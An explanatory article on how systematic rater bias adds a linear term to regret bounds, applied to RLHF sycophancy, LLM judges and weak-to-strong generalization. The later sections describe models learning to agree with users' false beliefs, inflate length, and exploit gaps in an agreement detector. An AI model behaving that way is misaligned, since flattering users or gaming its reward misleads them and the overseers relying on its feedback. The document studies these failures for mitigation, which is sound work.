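# Systematic overseer bias in regret guarantees

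## Regret, judged loss and the term that bias adds

A regret bound is a proven limit on how much worse a learning algorithm can do, over a long run of decisions, than the best single policy it could have followed from the start. Such bounds need few assumptions about the world, and the proofs for the simplest algorithms are short.

The regret guarantee concerns performance as measured by the feedback, which often comes from an overseer (a human rater, a group of raters, or another AI model). Some of an overseer's errors cancel over many judgments, but systematic errors don't, as when a rater consistently gives better marks to flattering answers. With such errors, a learner with an excellent regret bound converges on what the overseer rewards, and its loss on the objective people care about can grow in proportion to time for as long as training runs.

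### Rounds, policies and regret

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies algorithms that repeatedly act, observe the result and adjust. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes it as a repeated game. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one option from a fixed set, suffers a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (worst possible), and gets feedback. With full information, the feedback covers every option, as when an investor can see the next day how every stock did, including those they didn't buy. With "bandit" feedback, it covers only the option the learner picked, as when a doctor sees how a patient responds to one treatment but not how the patient would have responded to the others.

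The options can be single outputs, such as an answer to a question, or policies, which are rules that specify an output for each situation.

Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a comparator, usually the policy in the set with the lowest total in hindsight. If the learner's losses over 10,000 rounds add up to 3,050 and the best policy's add up to 3,000, the regret is 50. This is a modest standard, because a learner can have zero regret and still perform badly if every policy in the set is bad.

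A well-known algorithm called Hedge shows how a regret bound comes about. Each of N options starts with a weight of 1. In every round the learner picks an option with probability proportional to its weight, then multiplies each option's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small number called the learning rate. Options with high losses fade, and options with low losses take over. From the bound in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) it follows that Hedge's expected total loss exceeds that of any option by at most

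ηT + (ln N)/η.

The first part of the bound grows as the learner reacts more strongly to each round's losses, and the second grows as it reacts more slowly. Setting η to √((ln N)/T) makes the two parts equal, and the bound becomes 2√(T ln N). *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) restates a sharper version from Freund and Schapire, who devised Hedge. With η = √((8/T) ln N), regret is at most √((T/2) ln N).

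Total regret of order √T means average regret of order 1/√T, which goes to zero as T grows. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves it. In general, no algorithm can improve on this rate. Seldin gives the case in which every option's loss is a fair coin flip. Any learner's expected total loss is then T/2, but the best of N options will by chance end up roughly √((T/2) ln N) below that, so every learner has about that much regret against it.

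### Noise and bias

When an overseer supplies the feedback, each output has a true loss, which is how bad it is by the objective we care about, and a judged loss, which is how bad the overseer says it is. The learner observes only the judged loss. For a given output, bias is the expected judged loss minus the true loss, so a negative bias means leniency. Noise is the rest of the error, and its mean is zero. Suppose single grades of an answer have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are too lenient by 0.15 on average. Averaging 10,000 independent grades reduces the standard deviation to 0.002 but leaves the bias at -0.15.

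Hu, Prashanth and colleagues (2016), in *(Bandit) Convex Optimization with Biased Noisy Gradient Oracles*, found the same difference in a related problem, where an algorithm searches for the lowest point of a curve using imperfect readings of its slope. Their lower bound on the final error shrinks as 1/√T when the readings are noisy but unbiased, but stays constant when the readings have a constant bias.

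Hiring more raters helps with noise only. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, analysed learning from M sources of feedback at once. The statistical part of their regret bound falls to about √(T/M), so a hundred raters cut it by a factor of ten. The part that comes from systematic error has no M in it. (That is a worst-case result. If raters lean in different directions, averaging will cancel some of the lean, and the shared part stays.)

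### From judged regret to true regret

Judged regret is the learner's total judged loss minus that of the policy with the lowest judged loss. Bounds such as Hedge's limit this quantity. True regret is the learner's total true loss minus that of the policy with the lowest true loss, which may be a different policy. The question is how far true regret can exceed judged regret.

In round t, let xₜ be the learner's output and yₜ the output of the truly best policy. Write L for true loss, J for expected judged loss and b for bias. All three may vary from round to round. By definition, for any output x,

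J(x) = L(x) + b(x).

Now take the learner's shortfall in one round, L(xₜ) − L(yₜ), and replace each true loss with judged loss minus bias:

L(xₜ) − L(yₜ) = [J(xₜ) − J(yₜ)] + [b(yₜ) − b(xₜ)].

Add this up over all T rounds. The left side becomes the true regret. On the right, the first bracket becomes the learner's total judged loss minus that of the truly best policy. Judged regret uses a different comparator, the policy that looks best to the overseer, and by construction that policy's judged total is no higher than the truly best policy's. So the sum of the first bracket is at most the judged regret, and

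true regret ≤ judged regret + Σ [b(yₜ) − b(xₜ)].

The remaining sum is the term that bias adds. It counts how much more harshly the overseer treats the best policy's outputs than the learner's. Let ε be the largest size of the bias on any single output. The bracket is then greatest when the overseer marks yₜ too harshly by ε and xₜ too leniently by ε, which gives

true regret ≤ judged regret + 2εT.

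Noise drops out of this on average, because the learner commits to its output before the round's noise occurs. Dividing by T bounds average true regret by average judged regret plus 2ε. The judged part can go to zero, but bias can leave some average true regret however many rounds of the same feedback the learner collects. This remainder is the bias floor, and it is at most 2ε.

Several groups have proved the inequality in the course of other work. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, studied an adversary who tampers with the feedback. They let C be the total corruption, which is the largest error on any option in each round, summed over rounds. Their inequality has 2C where the one above has 2εT. An overseer who is too lenient by 0.15 for 200 rounds and then recovers has C = 30, and so adds at most 60 to the difference between judged and true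 regret, however long training continues. They were interested in small C, and for random losses with a clear gap between the best option and the rest, they proved that a variant of Hedge has expected regret of order (ln N)/gap + C, which does not grow with T if C stays fixed. If the overseer's error persists, C keeps growing and can be as large as εT.

*On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) explains that whether to measure regret with true or corrupted losses depends on what is corrupted. The corrupted losses count if the experts' predictions are corrupted, because the learner then suffers those losses, while the original losses count if the corruption affects only what the learner observes. A biased overseer changes the grade but not the answer, so true losses are the right measure here. Ito also notes that the two regrets differ by at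 most 2C in either direction, so bias can make true regret smaller or larger than judged regret.

The derivation holds for any learning algorithm, and the bias may change over time or depend on what the learner did earlier. The losses also need not be random. *Non-stochastic Bandits With Evolving Observations* (Bar-On and Mansour, 2024) gives a bound of the same form for losses that an adversary fixes in advance. Under bandit feedback with N options, the judged part of that bound is of order √(NT), up to logarithmic factors, and the corruption still adds a term C.

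### Whether the factor of 2 is real

The 2ε upper bound is tight. An overseer can come arbitrarily close to it, though only by being wrong about two outputs in opposite directions.

Let ε be 0.15, and suppose the best answer has a true loss of 0.30 and a rival has 0.59. The overseer overstates the best answer's loss by 0.15, giving 0.45, and understates the rival's by 0.15, giving 0.44, so the rival looks better. A learner that always picks the rival has zero judged regret but a true regret of 0.29 per round. Over T = 10,000 rounds that adds up to 2,900, compared with a ceiling of 2εT = 3,000. If the rival's true loss is 0.599, the total rises to 2,990. At 0.60 the judged losses tie, so the rival no longer looks better.

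The learner in this example performs perfectly on the judged scale, and in the worst case no cleverer algorithm could avoid a loss of the same order. Amir and colleagues show this with two options whose true mean losses are 0 and 1, in an order unknown to the learner. The adversary reports a loss of zero for both during the first C rounds. The learner cannot tell them apart, so in expectation it picks the bad option half the time and loses at least C/2. Shi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for comparison feedback ("this response is better than that one"). If the average deviation from correct preferences does not shrink as rounds accumulate, no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

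### A flattering answer

A milder overseer is more realistic. Suppose the learner chooses in every round between an accurate answer and a flattering one. The accurate answer has a true loss of 0.30, which the overseer judges correctly. The flattering answer has a true loss of 0.40, but the overseer judges it at 0.25, a bias of −0.15. Assume the overseer grades both answers each round, without noise, and that training lasts 10,000 rounds.

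With two options over 10,000 rounds, Hedge's judged regret is at most √(5,000 × ln 2), about 59, which is only 0.006 per round. A learner that always flatters has a judged regret of zero, but its true regret is 0.10 × 10,000 = 1,000.

The regret in this example is 1,000, which is 2,000 below the general ceiling of 3,000 for ε = 0.15. The bias affects only one of the two answers, so the bracket b(yₜ) − b(xₜ) is 0 − (−0.15) = 0.15 rather than 0.30, and the bias term is 1,500. The flattering answer also beats the accurate one by 0.05 per round on the judged scale, which lowers the regret by a further 500.

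Hedge starts at even odds between the flattering and the accurate answer. With the learning rate from the sharper bound (about 0.024), the odds move towards flattery by roughly 0.12% per round. It flatters about 76% of the time by round 1,000 and more than 99% by round 5,000. Over the whole run it gives the accurate answer in about 590 rounds. Its judged regret is about 29, well within the bound, and its true regret is about 940. The average judged loss falls from 0.275 to 0.25, which would look like steady improvement to anyone who saw only the overseer's grades, but the average true loss rises from 0.35 to 0.40.

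Longer training shrinks the per-round bound on judged regret but not the per-round loss from always flattering. Over a million rounds, the bound is about 589, or 0.0006 per round, while always flattering loses 100,000, which is still 0.10 per round.

If the overseer is less lenient, so that the bias on the flattering answer is −0.05, that answer's judged loss becomes 0.35. The accurate answer again has the lower judged loss, and Hedge moves towards it. The table compares the outcomes over 10,000 rounds for this bias, two other values and the original.

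| Bias on the flattering answer | Its judged loss | Rounds in which Hedge picks it | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | about 290 | about 29 |
| −0.05 | 0.35 | about 590 | about 59 |
| −0.099 | 0.301 | about 4,700 | about 470 |
| −0.15 | 0.25 | about 9,400 | about 940 |

At −0.05 the overseer is still wrong in every round, and the ceiling 2εT still allows about 1,000 of true regret on top of the judged regret. The actual figure is 59, and it grows only as √T, so the bias floor is zero.

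### When bias does no harm

In the long run the learner settles on the policy with the lowest judged loss. If that policy also has the lowest true loss, bias does not keep average regret above zero. When a rival's true loss exceeds the best policy's by a gap Δ, the best policy still has the lower judged loss as long as the overseer's favouritism towards the rival (the bias on the best policy minus the bias on the rival) is smaller than Δ. In the example Δ is 0.10, so favouritism of 0.05 is harmless in the long run but favouritism of 0.15 is not. If the only known limit is that no bias exceeds ε in magnitude, a gap larger than 2ε guarantees that the best policy has the lower judged loss.

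*The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (2022) gives the same condition for an evaluator prejudiced against a group of actions. A standard algorithm that ignores the prejudice has regret proportional to T if the truly best action is in the disadvantaged group and the action with the best evaluations is in the advantaged one.

In the table's third row, the bias is −0.099 and the ranking is still correct, but by a margin of only 0.001. Each time the learner picks the flattering answer, it loses 0.001 on the judged scale and 0.10 on the true one, so true regret is a hundred times judged regret. When the bias is just short of reversing the ranking, average true regret still goes to zero eventually, but it stays quite high in any run of ordinary length. Here, Hedge would need nearly nine million rounds to bring it down to 0.01.

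Bias of any size is also harmless unless the overseer is harsher on some outputs than on others. An overseer who adds 0.2 to every loss has a bias of +0.2 everywhere, so b(yₜ) − b(xₜ) is zero. The shift can change from round to round, as long as it is the same for all outputs within a round. Amir and colleagues use the fact that subtracting a constant from every option's loss changes neither the regret nor the probabilities with which Hedge chooses. When the feedback consists of comparisons, a constant shift never reaches the learner because, as Shi and colleagues point out, preferences depend only on differences.

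Some biases help. An overseer who dislikes flattery and assigns the flattering answer a loss of 0.50 exaggerates a real difference between it and the accurate answer, so Hedge finds the accurate answer sooner.

### How this differs from approximation error

Statistical learning theory already has a well-known constant that more data does not remove. In what theorists call agnostic learning, nobody assumes that the set of available policies contains an ideal one. The learner's average excess loss over the ideal then splits into the approximation error, which is the best available policy's excess over the ideal, and the average regret, which is the learner's excess over the best available policy. Data shrinks the regret and leaves the approximation error alone. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, quote a typical result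 for ordinary supervised learning, where a program fits a linear formula with d features to T examples. The average squared error is of order d/T + α², where α measures how far the truth lies from the closest linear formula. The d/T goes away and the α² stays. (When a learner has to choose actions on the basis of such a formula, they show, the error can also grow by a factor of √d.)

The bias floor resembles approximation error, but the usual remedy works differently on it. Enlarging the set of policies reduces approximation error because the best policy in the set comes closer to the ideal, but it also makes selection from limited data less reliable. Seldin illustrates this with a selector who picks one archer for a competition after each takes a single trial shot. A larger field is more likely to include a good archer, but also more likely to include a poor one who gets lucky that day.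 More trial shots solve this problem. In Hedge's bound, the effect of enlarging the set is small because the bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies. Going from two policies to two million multiplies it by less than five.

If the error comes from a scorer who always adds points to one archer's total, rather than from bad luck, more trial shots don't help. Adding archers can then do lasting damage, because the scorer may favour one of the newcomers.

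When the overseer is biased, giving the learner another policy to choose from can increase its true loss. Suppose the overseer grades flattering answers too leniently, at 0.25 instead of 0.40, on the half of the questions that concern its own work, and grades them correctly on the rest. Accurate answers have a loss of 0.30 on every question. If the learner can only choose between always flattering and always being accurate, the bias does no harm, because flattery has an average judged loss of (0.25 + 0.40)/2 = 0.325 and the learner settles on accuracy. A third policy, which flatters only on questions about the overseer's work, has an average judged loss of (0.25 + 0.30)/2 = 0.275. If this policy is available, the learner settles on it, and its average true loss is 0.35 instead of 0.30.

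The best available policy still has a true loss of 0.30, so the approximation error has not changed, and the overseer's largest bias is still 0.15. Yet the floor has risen from zero to 0.05, which adds 500 to the total true loss over 10,000 rounds, because the larger set contains a policy that benefits from the overseer's bias. A larger set may also contain outputs on which the overseer errs by more than on any earlier one, which raises ε. Larger sets are not necessarily worse on balance, since they may well contain policies that are truly better and also look better. But with a biased overseer, enlarging the set can raise the true loss of the policy a learner settles on, even though it can never raise the approximation error.

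The bias floor is irreducible only in the sense that more of the same feedback will not reduce it. The bias cannot be detected from the feedback alone. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) gives a pair of environments that produce identical feedback, and any policy must do badly in at least one of them. Other kinds of information can reduce the floor. Someone who checked 400 flattering answers against the facts, with each comparison scattering by 0.2, could estimate the leniency of 0.15 to within about 0.01 and correct the grades.

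Waiting for revised feedback can sometimes reduce the linear term that bias adds to regret. Bar-On and Mansour's model covers feedback that changes after the fact, such as the estimated value of an online advertisement, which changes after a click once the customer buys something or leaves. If the revised feedback comes within ε of the truth after a waiting period that is short compared with T, their bound has a linear term of order εT. For an overseer whose first judgment is off by 0.15 and whose revised judgment is off by 0.01, that term is of order 0.01T.

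## Language models trained by raters who reward agreement

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false. Suppose a user says they think muscle can turn into fat without exercise and asks whether this is true. A sycophantic model says yes, while a better answer explains that muscle can't turn into fat.

Sycophancy often increases when developers train a model on human preferences, even though this stage of training is meant to improve its behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how this can happen. It derives the reward that a system learns from raters' choices, then works out how optimising that reward changes the model.

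### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two steps. First, raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, to predict the raters' choices. Then developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The reward model stands in for the overseer, and its score is judged loss with the sign reversed.

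The usual formula for the first step is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that raters prefer response y to response y′ is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))),

where r is the reward. Responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

When a prompt contains a mistaken belief, we can divide the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can give agreement a higher average reward than correction. Shapira and colleagues measure rater bias by averaging the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), over all such pairs, where p is the probability that raters choose the agreeing response in a given pair. We call this average B.

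If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters exactly and data is unlimited, B equals the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. This is because, under the formula, the log-odds of each comparison are the difference between the two rewards, so the average log-odds are the difference between the average rewards. If raters choose the agreeing response 62% of the time in every such comparison, the reward gap is therefore about 0.5 in favour of agreement.

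B differs from how often agreement wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so embarrassing that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins about 54% of comparisons. But the few heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins in the average log-odds, which are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the learned reward is slightly higher for corrections.

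Real choices won't fit the formula exactly, so a positive B does not guarantee a positive reward gap. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is still positive if B is large enough relative to the fit's average error. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and the fitted ones are off by 0.02 on average, any B above 0.22 is enough, which corresponds to agreement winning a little over 55% of the time.

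Raters may favour agreement with a false belief because they find it kinder or more supportive, or because they hold the same belief themselves. Because of the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, but they do not test this.

There is some direct evidence that raters' errors are not just noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, removed the raters who gave the most inconsistent answers from their data. This reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had only added mean-zero noise, one would expect removing them to change the averages much less. (It doesn't follow that the remaining raters were right.)

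### What optimisation does to the model

In the second step, developers maximise the average reward minus a charge for moving away from the base model, the model as it was before this training. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, divided by a number β. A larger β makes movement cheaper, so it means stronger optimisation. The policy that solves this problem exactly is

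π(y) = π_base(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Practical training algorithms only approximate this.

Hedge produces the same kind of distribution, with the base model supplying the starting weights. If judged losses stay the same for t rounds, β corresponds to ηt, where η is Hedge's learning rate.

Let g(y) be 1 if a response agrees with the mistaken belief and 0 if it corrects it. Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues gives the change in the average of g that optimisation causes:

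new average − old average = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the base model's responses. The proof takes one line. The new average is the base model's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z, and subtracting the old average of g leaves the covariance divided by Z. The theorem holds for any bounded measure of behaviour, not only agreement. For a yes-or-no behaviour that the base model shows with probability p, the right-hand side becomes

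p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among responses that show the behaviour and m₀ is the average among those that don't.

Suppose the base model agrees with the user's mistake 20% of the time. Each agreeing response has a reward of 1.0 and each correction has 0.5, the gap that raters would produce if they preferred agreement 62% of the time. At β = 1 the weights are e^1 ≈ 2.72 and e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, so Z = 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 1.65 ≈ 1.86. The agreement rate rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.72 − 1.65)/1.86 ≈ 0.09, to 29%. At β = 5 the weights are about 148.4 and 12.2, and the model agrees 75% of the time. If the true loss is 1 for agreeing with the mistake and 0 for correcting it, then going from the base model to β = 5 raises average true loss from 0.20 to 0.75 and average reward from 0.60 to 0.88.

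Stronger optimisation doesn't always produce more agreement. Suppose one in ten corrections is unusually clear and gets a reward of 1.5, while the rest still get 0.5. Corrections then average 0.6, well below the 1.0 for agreement.

| Rewards for corrections | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 29% | 75% |
| One in ten at 1.5, the rest at 0.5 | 26% | 16% |

In the second row, agreement rises above its starting rate of 20% under weak optimisation and falls below it under strong optimisation. When β is small, the direction of change depends on which group has the higher average reward. When β is large, e^(βr) is far larger for the highest-reward responses than for the others, so the direction depends on which group contains those responses. Because B concerns the average reward, it reliably predicts the direction only under weak optimisation.

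The factor p(1 − p) also matters, because the raters' bias adds little agreement when the base model rarely agrees with the mistake. If the base model agrees in one in a thousand responses, the same rewards as in the first row raise agreement to only 1.2% at β = 5.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N responses and returning the one with the highest reward. For this "best-of-N" method, the change in behaviour is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of the base model's responses whose reward is no higher than that of a given response. This formula depends only on how the responses rank. If every agreeing response outranks every correction, best-of-N returns a correction only when all N samples are corrections. If the base model agrees 20% of the time, agreement rises to 59% at N = 4 and 97% at N = 16. These percentages would be the same if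 agreeing responses led by 0.001 in reward instead of 0.5.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap in three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their prompts came from SycophancyEval, a collection of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt they sampled 128 responses, instructing the model to support the user's view in 64 of them and to put accuracy first in the other 64.

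Agreement had a higher average reward than correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The proportion was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The two sets of responses may differ in more than agreement, because the instructions also affect tone. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or strength of sentiment, so part of the gap could come from a preference for encouraging answers. Some prompts are also poor tests of sycophancy, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

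They then ran best-of-N with a different model and no instructions to agree or disagree. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on the others. The theory makes this result likely, since the same reward model scored the responses in both stages, but the result does suggest that the gap measured on staged responses carries over to ordinary ones. The model that generated the responses also became more sycophantic after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

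### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It began to reverse the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

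Thumbs ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, which is the arrangement Shapira and colleagues expect to be worst. A modest change in weighting can also reverse the overall preference. Suppose, for illustration, that agreement receives 0.3 less reward than correction from the main signal and 0.5 more from the thumbs signal. Agreement then has a disadvantage of 0.06 when the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, and an advantage of 0.06 when it has 45%.

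OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update before release generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI measured the trial's success by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the trial largely repeated the judged loss on which the model had been trained. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

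In this case, a bias in feedback reached a deployed model, but the effect of the thumbs signal alone is unknown because the update combined several changes and OpenAI published no measurements that separate them. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

### A penalty on agreement

If developers know that the reward favours agreement, they can subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues ask for the smallest correction that leaves the trained model no more sycophantic than the base model. Among all policies that meet this condition, they find the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that uncorrected training would produce. It results from replacing the reward r with r − λ for responses that agree with a false belief, where

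λ = max{0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)}.

In the first row of the table, λ is 0.5 at both strengths, which equals the reward gap, and agreement returns to 20%. In the second row, λ is 0.34 at β = 1 and zero at β = 5, because at β = 5 optimisation already reduces agreement. The penalty is never set to reduce agreement below the base model's rate, so it doesn't remove any sycophancy the base model already has.

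To apply the penalty, developers must know which responses agree with the user and which prompts contain a false belief. The second is harder because it requires knowing the truth about whatever the user has claimed. If developers penalised agreement on every prompt, the model would learn to contradict users who are right. The exact formula also sets a separate λ for each prompt, which takes a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single value that limits agreement on average.

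They did not test the correction, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. They also warn that any practical detector of agreement will make mistakes, and that a model trained against it may learn to exploit those mistakes.

In the worked example, suppose a quarter of the agreeing responses are so hedged that the detector misses them. Of the base model's responses, 15% are detected agreement, 5% are undetected agreement and 80% are corrections. At β = 5, the formula, using the detector's labels, gives a λ of about 0.40, which holds detected agreement at 15%, as intended. But undetected agreement grows from 5% to 37%, so total agreement rises from 20% to 52% while the detector shows no change.

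### When correcting one bias feeds another

Something similar can happen between different biases, even with a perfect detector for the bias that developers target. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a reward model and a length penalty, because reward models tend to favour long answers. At its highest setting, the penalty reduced average answer length from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words).

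After training with the length penalty, the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a less reliable predictor of whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the decline. This is probably because dropping the hedging shortens an answer, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers well.

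Measured sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, and Lamparth and colleagues did not try a penalty on agreement. They did find that, among 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In the first row of the table, the agreement penalty at β = 5 moves 55% of the probability from agreeing responses to corrections. If the same difference in length held there, the average response would become about 69 characters longer. Explaining a mistake might simply require the extra length, but nobody had asked for longer responses.

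The formula for the agreement penalty gives a more general reason for caution. Subtracting λ from every agreeing response makes corrections more likely, but doesn't change the relative probabilities within either group. If the reward also favours overconfident corrections over careful ones, the penalty leaves that preference in place and makes overconfident corrections more common overall.

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can establish that the correction worked, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. Their proof describes four cases with the same test data, reward model and correction but different base models. The scores are identical, but training leads to four different outcomes, which are a clean success, a success with side effects, a shift to another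 bias and an overcorrection. The scores do not reflect these differences because the fixed set does not contain the responses that the trained model will produce.

A sufficient test would compare the models trained before and after the correction, measuring the true reward of their outputs and any change in other suspect features. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published correction methods, and none came with all of this evidence. The test is demanding because it requires the true reward on new outputs, and it can only rule out a shift to features that someone measures.

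### Judges that are themselves models

Developers increasingly replace human raters with language models. This avoids errors caused by fatigue or offence, but policies trained on a model's scores can still inherit its biases. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model separately under five judges that used the same written scoring criteria. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a test of health advice, depending on the judge, compared with 0.257 before training.

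The judges seem to share a bias toward longer responses. Before training, about 4% of the model's responses reached a limit of 4,000 characters. After training, the figure was 16% under a Gemini judge, 43% under GPT-4o mini, 76% under DeepSeek-V3.1 and 97% under gpt-oss-120b. A length penalty with the GPT-4o mini judge cut the average length from 3,869 to 1,815 characters without lowering the score. This suggests that much of the extra text was useless, although the test cut off long answers, which gave short ones some advantage.

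Averaging two of the judges did not help much, since the resulting model scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 that the same judges produced separately. Discarding the responses on which they disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. The best combination, which used a different pair of judges and gave more weight to whichever was more confident, reached 0.364. But this kind of filter works only where judges disagree. If they all overrate long responses, they will agree with each other and the error will look like reliable feedback.

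This fits the regret bound of Shi and colleagues, in which the systematic part does not shrink as sources are added. Liu, Harrington and their co-authors likewise caution that combining judges does not remove the judges' shared biases, though they did not measure how much bias remains. HealthBench scores also come from a model, GPT-4o mini, so they do not measure true loss directly. A judge from another model family gave similar rankings, which is reassuring only to the extent that the two judges don't share biases.

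### Students that outperform their supervisors

So far the learner has done roughly as well as its feedback allowed, but there is good evidence that learners can do better. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones, and the strong models consistently outperformed their supervisors. GPT-4, trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor and an extra training term that encouraged confident answers, performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

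Those models are long out of date, but the result still matters for the theory. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have zero judged loss and be exactly as good as the supervisor. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor only where its answers differ from the supervisor's labels, and judged loss counts each difference as an error. The student benefits because it has not fully minimised judged loss. Its earlier training makes the right answers easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes.

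The method with the confidence term can't be relied on for sycophancy. OpenAI's *weak to strong generalization* reports that it did not work on ChatGPT preference data, the kind of data where raters' preference for agreement would appear.

Later theory clarifies which mistakes a student picks up. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study students that learn by linear methods with squared-error loss. In the simplest case, a student inherits in full any supervisor error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5, and the student's error is either 3 or 6, depending on the direction in which the supervisors are wrong, so the student can end up less accurate than the labels it was trained on.

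"Agree with the user" is a simple pattern that a large language model can almost certainly represent, so on this account the model would inherit that bias in full. The account covers only linear learners, but the finding that the reward models favoured agreement on 30–40% of prompts supports the same conclusion.

As with biased feedback in general, the labels alone don't show which kind of error they contain. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the resulting students are identical and only the truth differs. In one world, a supervisor has a squared error of 11.25 and its student 8.25, while in the other the same supervisor has 3.25 and its student 4.25. Comparing supervisors shows only how their errors differ, so it can't detect an error they share.

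Researchers have also run experiments on *systematic* errors. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors that had learned a misleading shortcut. For example, a supervisor trained mostly on photographs of cows in pastures and camels in deserts may go by the background instead of the animal. The student then learns from the supervisor's labels on a second set of photographs. In their mathematical model, the student always outperforms the supervisor once it has enough labels, provided that unusual cases such as a camel on grass are equally common in both sets. Otherwise, it can fail to do so even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the difference in frequency grows.

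Tests with real images and ten pairs of models supported the theory. Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident was a partial remedy. This helped consistently when the two sets differed a lot, and nobody had to identify the unusual cases. However, it depends on the student being confident on the right examples, which seems less likely if the bias affects nearly all the labels.

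Patterned errors can do less harm than random ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares two equally accurate sets of labels, one generated by a language model and the other containing errors placed at random. Llama models given the model-generated labels as examples did substantially better, perhaps because those labels fitted the models' own understanding of the task. But the model that generated those labels was trying to be consistent with itself, and errors caused by an outside rater's preference for agreement may not fit a model's understanding as well.

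### Whether the advantage lasts

If a student outperforms its supervisor because it doesn't fully fit the supervisor's labels, it should lose that advantage as it fits them better. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) work this out in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* for two-layer networks in which only the second layer learns. The supervisor is a narrow network that has learned from true labels as well as its size allows. Its remaining errors are fixed, so they count as bias rather than noise. The student is a very wide network that learns only from the supervisor's labels.

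During training, one part of the student's error falls as the student learns the true pattern, and the other part rises as it picks up the supervisor's particular mistakes. If training stops at a good moment, the student's error can be on the order of the square of the supervisor's. No stopping time does better than the square. On a scale where a model that has learned nothing has an error of 1, a supervisor with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of around 0.01. With unlimited training, the student's error rises back to 0.1 because the student reproduces the supervisor.

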